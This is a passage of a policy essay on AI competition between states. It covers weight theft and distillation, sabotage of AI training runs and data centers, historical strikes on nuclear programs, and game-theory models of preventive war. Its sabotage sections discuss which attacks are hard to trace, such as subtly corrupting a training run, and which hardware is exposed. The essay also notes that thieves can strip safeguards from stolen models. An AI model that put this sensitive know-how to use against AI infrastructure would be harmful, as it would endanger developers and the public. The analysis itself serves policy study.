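Lohn thinks AI is making this sort of theft easier. In the past, a spy who stole the blueprints for a chip-making machine still lacked the decades of experience needed to keep it running. Companies are now writing that experience down for AI agents to use, which also puts it where a hacker can copy it. Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the developer's secrets as well. The weights and secrets together would be far more valuable than the weights alone.

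### Theft compared with distillation

Distillation gives a lagging state some of the same benefits without a break-in. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, the stronger model can supply answers to train on, clean training data, and grade the weaker model's attempts at difficult problems. This work runs on American chips, which leaves China's own chips free for other uses, whereas a stolen model would have to run on the thief's chips.

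Washington's September accusation, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It alleges that:

- the six companies have extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024
- the companies used networks of resellers, known as transfer stations, to get around bans on Chinese customers
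- Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5
- distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy and not just a supplement
- the Chinese government probably knew

The agencies say that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, long after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later updates of the Chinese models.

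China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies. Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private talks in Chengdu in July. According to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), they said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

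Neither government disputes that Chinese companies distil American models, but they disagree about whether this is wrong. Outside observers are also divided on how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have closed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

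CNAS takes the threat seriously but explains why outsiders cannot determine how much distillation helps Chinese models. A proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and outside analysts have neither the model nor the data. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, which may be the easiest skills to distil, but a developer short of money and chips would choose to work on those skills anyway. The agencies' claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese development therefore goes further than the public evidence.

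Distillation cannot reproduce a leading model in full. The student model learns only from the answers it collects, and American developers can hide their model's reasoning, close accounts or, as the three agencies recommend, subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers. A state with stolen weights faces none of these defences. It can remove the safeguards, question the model as often as its chips allow, and then train smaller models on the answers. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* calls this "take and transfer" and warns that it could help China get around its chip shortage. The smaller models would help because they need fewer chips to run, but some of the original model's skill is lost in the transfer.

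### Why unreleased models attract thieves

A rival also cannot distil a model that it cannot query. Lohn gave the example of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had opened only to selected partners when he testified. He told the commission that China would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. Anthropic has since released Fable 5, the filtered version of Mythos 5, but the filters block many of the hacking requests that a foreign agency would most want to test.

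Lohn thinks China had only limited reasons to steal American AI until recently. That began to change when the best models became useful for hacking. Their developers also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which an intelligence service could use immediately, even if it never ran the model. Stan (2026) reports in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* that China's security minister, Chen Yixin, has since named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure. That concern gives China a defensive reason to obtain the models.

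An unreleased model also stays useful for longer. If the owner has kept it private for three months, it is three months further ahead of anything the thief could distil or download. The owner's researchers may also be using it to build the next model.

Lohn nevertheless warns American officials against assuming that China shares their goals. He thinks American companies are racing to build the most capable AI, whatever it takes, in the hope that it will improve itself and give them a runaway lead, while China is racing to get its models widely used. Chinese companies give away models that are good enough for most purposes, which takes customers from American firms and reduces American influence. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) compares this to Huawei's strategy in telecoms, in which cheap equipment made other countries dependent on Chinese suppliers. Brookings' *China is running multiple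 AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of industry constraints and partly because of government policy.

A state that wants market reach has less use for the very best model, because a free model that is three months old can win most of the same customers. But China's pursuit of reach may reflect its shortage of chips as much as its preferences. Anthropic observes that Chinese developers seem to be moving away from open models and keeping their best work private. Chinese military researchers have also trained defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Even if China aims for market reach, its security services may still want the most capable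 model for themselves.

### What a weaker state would want

Russia has no frontier model, and stealing one would not make it a competitor in AI. Banerjee argues that Russia has too few chips to undercut OpenAI by selling access to a stolen model. Any public service would also risk exposing the theft. Russia also has no large research programme that the model could speed up.

A state that stole a model's weights would want the model for particular jobs, such as hacking, surveillance or weapons design, which need few chips and benefit from having the safeguards removed. It might also sell the weights. Banerjee guesses that another government might pay $100 million or more, but doubts the market is large, because the most likely buyers are already in the AI race and open models are only a few months behind. A weaker state that stole know-how it couldn't use might also sell it to a state that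 could.

Those open models also limit what Russia gains by keeping the weights for itself. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a stolen model is worth having only until a free one matches it. Free models took about three months to catch up on Raschka's measure of general ability and six to seven months on Barry's measure of hacking ability. For a state that mainly wants to hack, half a year with a better tool could still justify an expensive operation.

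China has more to gain because it has the engineers and at least some of the chips to turn one theft into better models of its own. It also has more reason to steal know-how along with the weights.

### When theft restores parity

By stealing model weights, a state that is behind in AI can catch up almost immediately in work that needs few chips. Hacking is the clearest example, and there the state stays even until the owner deploys a better model. China, or even a much weaker state, could plausibly do this today.

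Parity across a whole economy or military is much harder to achieve. The thief would need roughly as many chips as the owner, unless extra copies of the model add little to the task. It would also need to keep up afterwards, by stealing each new model or learning to build equally good ones. China has the engineers to build such models but far too few chips.

If AI comes to do most AI research, a state that steals a rival's weights once will probably not keep up for long if the rival has several times as many chips and uses them for research. The most likely exceptions are that the rival slows down, that it spreads its chips across many competing companies while the thief pools its own, or that its export controls fail. In the first two cases, the thief could catch up even though the rival still had far more chips in total.

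## How an AI project could be disabled and what attacks have achieved

A state with too few chips to benefit much from a stolen model could try to narrow the gap by disabling the owner's chips. The methods range from malicious code to missile strikes. They differ in how easily the victim can trace them and how long the damage lasts, but hardly any would destroy a finished model.

### What an attacker could aim at

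An AI project needs a working training run, electricity and cooling, a supply of parts, buildings to house the machines, and skilled people. An attacker could attack any of these. The durations in the table are rough.

| Target | How visible the attack is | How long the damage might last | What repair takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Often looks like an ordinary fault | Hours after a crash, weeks or months if errors go unnoticed | Restarting from a saved copy |
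| Power and cooling | The outage is obvious but the culprit may not be | Days to a year or more | Replacing large equipment that may be on back-order |
| Supply of parts | Hard to tell from a normal delay | Months to years | Finding or building another supplier |
| Buildings | Unmistakable | Six months or more | Rebuilding, and buying new chips |
| People | A killing is obvious, blackmail or recruitment is not | Depends on how few people share the knowledge | Hiring and training successors |

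Training runs are the easiest part of an AI project to disrupt unnoticed, partly because they often fail anyway. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or roughly eight times a day. Meta still kept the run going more than 90% of the time. Like other developers, it regularly saved copies of the half-trained weights, called checkpoints, from which it could restart. Someone who merely crashes a run therefore delays the developer by a few hours.

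An intruder does more harm by quietly altering the data or the arithmetic so that the model learns badly. The developer has to realise that the disappointing results are not just bad luck, work out when the trouble began, and go back to a checkpoint from before that date. If it takes two months to notice the problem, it loses the training done in that time.

Power and cooling are harder to restore. AI chips sit so close together that they overheat within minutes if the cooling fails. The Modern War Institute at West Point expects single training runs to soon need up to a gigawatt of electricity, enough for a city. A developer cannot quickly find that much power elsewhere. Generators can cover a short outage, but manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, so replacing one is slow.

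States have long attacked the people who work on rivals' weapons programs. Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025 alone. Killing researchers would probably delay an AI company less, because secret weapons programs often depend on a few specialists, while the leading AI companies employ thousands of people and ideas pass quickly between them.

### The estimate of a $20,000 attack

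*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, concludes that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion data center for more than six months. These are the best-known figures on the cost of disabling a data center.

The study took a year and drew on interviews with more than 100 people, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers and executives of companies that build data centers. In November 2024, the study team took former special forces operators and intelligence professionals to tour a data center that housed a large cloud company's AI machines. One operator with direct experience of similar missions judged that attackers who already had the right parts could destroy a key component for less than $20,000. The team then asked the site's head of security how long he would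 need to get it running again. He replied, "A year? Six months at least."

The estimate therefore combines one operator's view of the cost with one manager's view of the repair time. Outside engineers cannot check either number, because nobody carried out the attack and Harris and Harris, with good reason, blacked out the component and the method. Harris and Harris also favour a heavily guarded national AI project, and alarming findings help their case. They also repeat unconfirmed claims by company insiders that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

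The cost estimate is the less reliable of the two numbers. One of the operators said that simple, inexpensive additions to the building would block the cheapest versions of the attack, so a site that has installed them since 2024 may be much harder to disable. The repair time seems more reliable because it depends on how quickly manufacturers can deliver replacements, and Harris and Harris found that many critical components were on back-order for years, though they concede that emergency government powers could shorten the wait considerably.

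Many of those parts come from China. According to Harris and Harris, most transformer substations in the United States contain Chinese-made components, some of which could give a saboteur a way in. They expect China to delay deliveries to American data centers if the race tightens, without announcing a policy. American buyers might attribute the longer waits to high demand. China could thus slow an American project, or prolong repairs after an attack, without doing anything that could be called an act of war.

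One exposed part is the baseboard management controller, a small chip that monitors a server's temperature and power and keeps running when the server is off. A single Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the world's supply. Harris and Harris think Chinese intelligence is probably already targeting ASPEED. They want an American alternative, but moving supply chains like this one to the United States or its allies would take years.

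### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, which rents out storage and computing power. According to The Intercept (2026), no country had deliberately attacked commercial data centers in wartime before that month. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* describes severe fires and power cuts at both sites, and further damage from the firefighting. Soon afterwards a drone damaged a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, apparently by landing close to it.

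The failed services were ordinary cloud hosting that customers across the Middle East used to run their own systems. Amazon divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are separate sites meant to take over for one another. The Bahrain region suffered damage in several zones at once and went offline. One of the three zones in the Emirates region never came back online.

On September 15, more than six months after the strikes, Amazon told customers that it could not restore data stored only in that zone. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers had long since resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Others had no second copy or had kept it too close to the first. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* concludes that spreading data across the zones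 of one region gives little protection when an attack hits several of them.

Although Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, in September it was still replacing the wrecked equipment and had no date for reopening. The war probably slowed the work, since few contractors want to rebuild a site that may come under fire again. Even so, a repair time of more than six months is consistent with what the security manager told Harris and Harris.

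Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. The attacks on data centers did not stop there:

- On March 5, American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran in response, according to Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*.
- On March 31, Iranian state media threatened a list of American companies that included Microsoft, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* adds that another drone reportedly hit an Amazon site in Bahrain the next day.
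- By September the Emirates were considering putting data centers underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

The United States had done less to prepare. In June, the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) noted that the government still had not designated data centers as critical infrastructure, a status that brings federal help with security.

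Iran's inexpensive drones closed large modern facilities for more than half a year, and whether the data survived depended almost entirely on whether someone had kept a copy far away. The attacks are better evidence of the physical damage a strike can do than of how much it would delay a powerful AI model. They are poor evidence of delay because Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building such a model.

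### Why an attack buys only delay

A model's weights are also data, so an attacker who wanted to eliminate a finished model would have to destroy every copy at about the same time, including those serving customers in many data centers, the backups, and any copy a foreign intelligence service had already stolen. Even a strike that destroyed all of a company's data centers would leave the model intact if the company kept a copy on an encrypted drive in a distant vault. The company would be short of machines to run the model until it repaired its data centers or rented others.

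Strict protection against theft could make destruction somewhat easier. If a company keeps its weights in only a few guarded places, an attacker has fewer places to bomb. The company can avoid most of this problem by keeping a spare copy under equally heavy guard, but it has to arrange this before an attack.

Theft and sabotage also work well together, provided the theft comes first. National security professionals told Harris and Harris that one such sequence was a very real possibility. In it, an American company comes close to superintelligence, China copies what it needs, Chinese agents then sabotage the company in ways that are hard to trace, and Chinese developers finish the work at home.

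Even if an attacker destroyed every copy, the owner could train the model again, and for many models that now takes less computing than outsiders had thought. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were ahead of every other model at the time. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is mainly about how developers could agree to slow down, but the figure also matters to anyone planning an attack. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms for the low figure.

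An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs perhaps 400 trillion useful operations a second during training. At that speed, 100,000 of them would need 29 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A country with a million such chips spread evenly over 20 sites could lose 18 of the sites and still repeat the run in a month, if it used all 100,000 remaining chips.

Kaplan's figure covers most but not all of the year's Claude models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum user backslashN inferred from the disclosure that clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be able to train dangerous models, in which case an attacker could not find them all either. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have needed more than 10²⁶ operations. If one of them took ten times that many, the same 100,000 chips would need 290 days.

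Better training methods shorten the delay further, because they let the surviving chips do more. If a state loses half of its chips and methods keep improving as they did from 2012 to 2023, the remaining chips can do as much after about eight months as all of them could before the attack. In general, the wait in years is the logarithm of the ratio of original chips to surviving chips, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which methods improve each year.

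Estimates of that improvement vary widely. The pace from 2012 to 2023 works out to about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Wait after losing half the chips | Wait after losing nine-tenths |
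|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8 months | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 5 months | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 3 months | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 7 months |

The bottom two rows are probably too optimistic for a country in the lead. MIRI's figures measure how efficiently developers can reach a level that somebody has already reached, when they can learn from the pioneer's publications and products. The leader has nobody to copy and needs chips to test new methods, and Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Destroying nine-tenths of a country's chips would therefore slow the improvements that the table relies on. However, the table leaves out repairs and new purchases, which would shorten the wait.

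The same strike would probably set China back for longer than it would the United States, because export controls and the small output of Chinese chip makers would make it much harder for China to buy new chips.

An act of war that delays the leader by only a few months can still change who is ahead, because the lead itself is only a few months. Suppose a laggard three months behind cuts the leader's speed in half for six months and keeps working at its usual pace. The leader makes three months' progress and the laggard makes six, so they end up level. If the leader had to stop altogether, the laggard would end up three months ahead. This is why Harris and Harris argue that a long outage could be decisive in a close race.

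That arithmetic assumes that the attacker's own data centers keep running. After the strikes on Amazon, those in Tehran stayed untouched for four days.

### What attacks on nuclear programs achieved

Governments have much more experience attacking nuclear programs than AI projects. Those attacks delayed nuclear programs by varying amounts of time, and several of the targeted countries later built larger or better hidden programs.

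On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Iraq never rebuilt it, and for ten years the raid looked like a complete success. After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors discovered a large secret program to enrich uranium. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the raid had set off this program. Iraq had been moving towards the ability to build a bomb without a firm decision to do so, but after the raid Saddam Hussein gave the scientists a clear order and far more money and staff. Their technical route was slower than a reactor might have been, and they wasted much effort, but by 1991 they were close to having a weapon.

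Dan Reiter, another political scientist, argued in a 2005 article on Osirak that the raid did not substantially delay Iraq's program and may have hastened it. The reactor was badly suited to making bomb material, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. Defenders of the raid can point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it went to war in 1991. Nobody can know what Saddam would have done with a working reactor, so how many years Israel gained, if any, is a matter of opinion.

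An attack does not always make the target more determined. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help, and as far as anyone knows Syria never tried again. Syria had relied heavily on foreign expertise, and civil war broke out less than four years later. Iraq, by contrast, had its own scientists and the oil money to pay them. The United States and China look far more like Iraq in this respect.

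The Stuxnet worm hit Iran's plant at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. It made the centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while showing the operators normal readings, so for months they blamed the failures on poor workmanship. Roughly 1,000 of about 9,000 centrifuges broke. American officials privately claimed that this and related efforts had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Many outside analysts think the delay was shorter, because the plant's total output of enriched uranium kept rising during the attack. Iran replaced the broken machines within months, and by 2013 it had installed about twice as many as before.

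Stuxnet nevertheless had an advantage over a bomb, because Iran did not know for some time that it had been attacked. No war followed. The worm also reached machines with no internet connection, probably on a portable drive, so isolating a network may not be enough to protect a training run.

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, including Fordow, an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. An early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency suggested that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, but a week later the Pentagon's spokesman said one to two years. Much of the disagreement was over roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which could have supplied around ten bombs with further enrichment and which inspectors could no longer account for after the attack. Like a file of model weights, the uranium had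 taken a large plant years to produce but was easy to move, and a few trucks could have carried it away before the bombing. Iran also suspended its cooperation with the inspectors, so its enemies knew less about the program after the bombing than before.

Eight months after the June 2025 war, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, and Washington again cited the nuclear program among its reasons. They did not trust whatever delay they had gained in 2025 to last. The 2026 campaign is too recent to judge by its results, since the 1981 raid on Osirak was considered a clean success until 1991.

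The United States faced a similar choice over China in the early 1960s and decided not to attack. President Kennedy took the prospect of a Chinese bomb very seriously, and in July 1963 his envoy in Moscow sounded out Nikita Khrushchev about joint action, without success. A State Department study in spring 1964 found that China would probably rebuild whatever the United States destroyed, and that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack, and China tested one on October 16.

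American intelligence had expected that bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. The Americans had therefore misjudged how far part of China's program had come, and a strike based on what they knew might have concentrated on the wrong plants. The feared consequences of China's bomb mostly did not occur, and President Nixon visited Beijing within eight years. His visit shows that officials can badly overestimate what a rival will do with a new weapon, though one favourable outcome is little evidence of how safe restraint was.

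These cases are an imperfect guide to AI, mainly because nuclear programs take many years. A six-month delay meant little to a program like Iraq's, but in AI it could erase a country's entire lead. The target's response may be more comparable. Iraq hid its work after the raid, and Iran had already built Fordow inside a mountain. After a strike, an AI power would have good reason to scatter its chips, bury its most important sites and put the military in charge. The next attack would then be harder to carry out, and the rival would know less about its target.

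### Who wants to prepare for such strikes

*Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026), by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, contains the most detailed recent proposal. He considers how the United States and China might behave as artificial general intelligence (AGI) approaches, meaning AI that performs as well as people on a wide variety of tasks. The United States is ahead for now, but Stokes thinks China could make a surprise breakthrough and reach AGI first. He wants Washington to work out in advance what it would do in that case.

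As one answer, he recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer a Chinese AGI. He argues that China's record of taking American technology would justify this legally and morally. He admits that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organised to steal technological secrets.

Another way to disable an AI project is by force. Stokes writes that the government should consider extreme measures, including military strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before China has finished it. He is asking for preparation rather than an attack, and recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. At an event a week after the report appeared, he added that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify intervening. Planners would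 also have to choose targets and weapons, and weigh the danger of a general war.

From the first day of an American superintelligence project, Harris and Harris would pair it with counterintelligence operations that disrupt similar projects abroad. Those operations would use each new AI capability as it became available. This sabotage would be routine and continue throughout the race, whereas Stokes's strikes would be a last resort in an emergency.

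William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Washington watchdog Project on Government Oversight, objects to any plan for strikes on China, which he warns would "risk starting a shooting war between two nuclear armed powers". He also calls it "the height of recklessness" to bomb data centers because of what China might or might not do with them later.

A supporter of Stokes could answer that planning an attack is different from launching one, and that a president with no plan might make a worse decision in a panic. Both points are true, but plans can leak. Chinese officials who learned that the Pentagon had a list of their data centers would probably start a list of American ones, if they don't already have one.

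Stokes's own analysis also gives reasons to doubt that strikes would work. He argues that AGI would not automatically make a state dominant, because the state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. He also warns that AGI may not arrive at one recognisable moment or in a way that outsiders can observe. A president waiting for proof that China was close to AGI might get it only after Chinese developers had finished the model and stored copies in several cities. Missiles could still slow China's use of that model by destroying the chips that run it, at the risk of nuclear war. A successful theft would leave China's copy untouched but would also give Washington one, and the United States has far more chips to run it on.

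## When fear of a rival's AI can lead to attack

Bombing a rival's data centers would risk nuclear war and probably gain only a few months, so a government would need a strong motive to do it. That motive could be fear of an imminent attack or fear of being at the rival's mercy in a few years. Theorists explained how each fear can lead to an attack long before modern AI existed, and their reasoning is easiest to follow if neither state can steal the other's model.

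### The fear of a surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may shoot because he can guess what the householder is thinking. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

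A simple game shows how much fear it takes for a state to attack. Two states each decide whether to wait or strike, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other state's are the same.

| | The other state waits | The other state strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 0 |
| Strike | 2 | 1 |

Peace is the best outcome for both states, so a state that is sure the other will wait should wait too. If it is sure the other will strike, it should strike, because striking then gives it 1 and waiting gives it 0. If a state puts the chance of an attack at p, waiting is worth 3(1 − p) on average and striking is worth 2(1 − p) + p, so waiting is better as long as p is below one half.

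Suppose a new weapon makes surprise attacks more effective, so that striking first is worth 2.8 instead of 2. Both states still prefer peace, but waiting is now better only if p is below one sixth. In general the threshold is a/(a + b), where a is how much better peace is than a successful first strike (here 0.2) and b is how much better striking is than waiting if the other side attacks (here 1). As a shrinks towards zero, even a slight suspicion is enough to start a war.

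Suspicion can also compound. Suppose each government sees a 10% chance that the other's leaders are reckless and will strike regardless. That is below one sixth, so an ordinary government would wait. Now add a 10% chance that the other's leaders are nervous and would strike if they saw even a 5% risk of attack. Nervous leaders already see a 10% risk from reckless ones, so they strike. This raises the total chance of attack to 20%, which is above one sixth, so ordinary governments strike too. With the original payoff of 2, they would have waited.

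### Why a declining state may fight now

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail. One of his answers is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has a reason to bluff. Another is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large, rapid shift in power can cause war for this second reason even if neither side is hiding anything.

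Suppose a declining state and a rising one dispute something that yields 10 points a year for ten years, or 100 in all, and a war today would permanently settle who gets it. The declining state would have a 60% chance of winning, and each side would lose 10 points by fighting. War is therefore worth 50 points to the declining state (60 minus 10) and 30 to the rising one (40 minus 10). Both would do better to split the points 60–40 without a fight.

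But in a year the rising state will have a powerful new technology, and the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 20%. The remaining nine years are worth 90 points, so war would then be worth only 8 points to the declining state (18 minus 10), and the rising state would have no reason to offer it more. Even if the rising state gave up all 10 points in the first year, the declining state could count on only 18 points from peace, so it fights now for the 50 it expects from war.

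The 60–40 split would still suit both states, and the rising state would sign it today. But it can't commit to honoring the agreement, because no court could enforce it. A year later, the rising state could take 82 of the remaining 90 points instead of the 36 it had agreed to.

States can still stay at peace if a war would do them enough damage. In this example, the declining state would accept the first year's 10 points and stay at peace if a war would do it more than 50 points of damage. The damage from a nuclear war would outweigh almost anything two states could fight over, which is probably the main reason nuclear powers have avoided major wars with each other.

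### Why AI is closer to the second case

Schelling's fear is strongest when each side's weapons can destroy the other's. A missile can destroy enemy missiles in their silos, so whoever fires first faces fewer in return. But a data center is not a weapon ready to fire, so if China destroyed an American one, the United States would still have its missiles, drones and hackers, and China would be no safer from them.

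This could change if AI ran a rival's cyberattacks or commanded its drones, because destroying the rival's computers would then disarm it. Jim Mitre of RAND suggested a similar possibility to the US Senate in March 2025: AGI might find flaws in an enemy's cyberdefences well enough to deliver a "splendid first cyber strike", after which the victim could not retaliate in kind (Washington Times, 2025). Two states with such systems would be playing Schelling's game with a first-strike payoff not far below 3.

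For now, the commitment problem is the better description. A government that feared American superintelligence could ask Washington to promise never to use it for domination. Washington might mean it, but nobody could punish a state with a decisive strategic advantage for breaking its word, and a later president might not keep the promise. The shift in power could also come within months, too fast for the two countries to adjust their bargain year by year, as the United States and China did through four decades of Chinese growth.

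Bluffing and secrecy also affect whether a laggard attacks. Satellite images can help analysts estimate a data center's power supply, but they cannot show how capable the model inside is. A laggard might miss a real breakthrough, which would keep the peace for a while, or attack because of one that never happened.

### What makes a preventive attack more likely

The most thorough application of this theory to AI is by Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper that also appeared as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They assume rapid progress towards AGI and ask how it would affect international politics. They develop a framework of variables that raise or lower the pressure for preventive war, apply it to AGI, and work through three scenarios in which that pressure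 might lead to an attack.

They find that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last.

Each of those beliefs matters in the example of the declining state. If the state's chance of winning fell from 60% to only 58%, rather than to 20%, it would lose almost nothing by waiting. If the fall took ten years, the two sides could renegotiate as it happened. If the state expected to recover in the second year, it could put up with one bad year. Attack starts to look sensible only when leaders expect a shift that is large, fast and lasting, and many people who take AI seriously expect only one or two of these.

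The decision also depends on whether an attack would work. Past strikes on nuclear programs and on Amazon's data centers suggest that an attack would probably delay the rival's program rather than end it. The decision depends too on whether the worried state has alternatives, such as catching up on its own, negotiating, or copying the rival's model.

Burdette and Demelash also conclude that a preventive attack is more likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. Most discussion is about the second case, in which a desperate laggard attacks. But a state with a monopoly is a declining state in Fearon's sense, because it will lose its advantage once its rival has AGI too. It would be attacking while at its strongest, so it can expect the war to go well. It also knows what AGI can do, because it already has AGI. A laggard would have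 to guess at the danger and attack a stronger opponent.

The nuclear age offers some support for this. The states that considered preventive attacks on Soviet and Chinese nuclear programs already had the bomb and wanted to keep a rival from getting it. They did not attack, which fits the finding that the overall risk is low. If the pattern holds for AI, the state most likely to consider an attack is the one that is ahead, currently the United States.

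Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, asks whether it is better to explain to policymakers how powerful AI may become, or mostly to avoid the subject and hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives. Leaders who understood the technology would be better able to negotiate about it, but they would also have more reason to attack. Keeping quiet looks like the worse choice. AI companies constantly advertise their progress, so leaders will probably hear about a breakthrough anyway. A president who first thought about the subject during a crisis would have hours or days to decide instead of years.

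### How people behave in simulated races

Nobody has yet faced this decision, so researchers ask people to role-play it. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI development, typically has four teams, some representing governments such as China and the United States. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that government teams that thought they were falling behind sometimes turned to military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers said this concern had been growing over time.

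In RAND's *Day After Artificial General Intelligence* exercises, participants played advisers to the US government. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who thought AGI gave the first mover an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is close to what Burdette and Demelash would predict. Bypassing those procedures also adds a danger that their theory does not depend on, because officials would normally catch mistakes while following them.

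*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes earlier crisis games, held in early 2023, in which a rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy. The results probably differed so much from RAND's because the players had different ideas of what AI was. In 2023 they could treat it as one more improvement to a modern military, like better radar, while the RAND participants who wanted aggressive action thought the other side might keep its lead.

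Games like these are better evidence of how people reason than of how often war would happen. Players face no real consequences for bombing a data center, and the designers decide in advance how powerful the AI will be. Mathematical models are also limited by their designers' assumptions. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the race as a game between the United States and China. In its simplest version, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the option of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry even less stable. These results depend on the assumed payoffs, which other researchers think should be quite different.

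### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A month later Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that such a race would defeat its own purpose. They accept the assumptions of those who want to race and work out what else follows from them, without trying to predict whether superintelligence is coming.

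The case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, including the ability to escape nuclear retaliation, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If both assumptions are true, neither the United States nor China can let the other win, and China may decide that attacking American data centers and chip factories is less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack preemptive, though it is preventive in the sense used here.

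They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and they reject each of them:

- China might not realise what superintelligence would mean. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
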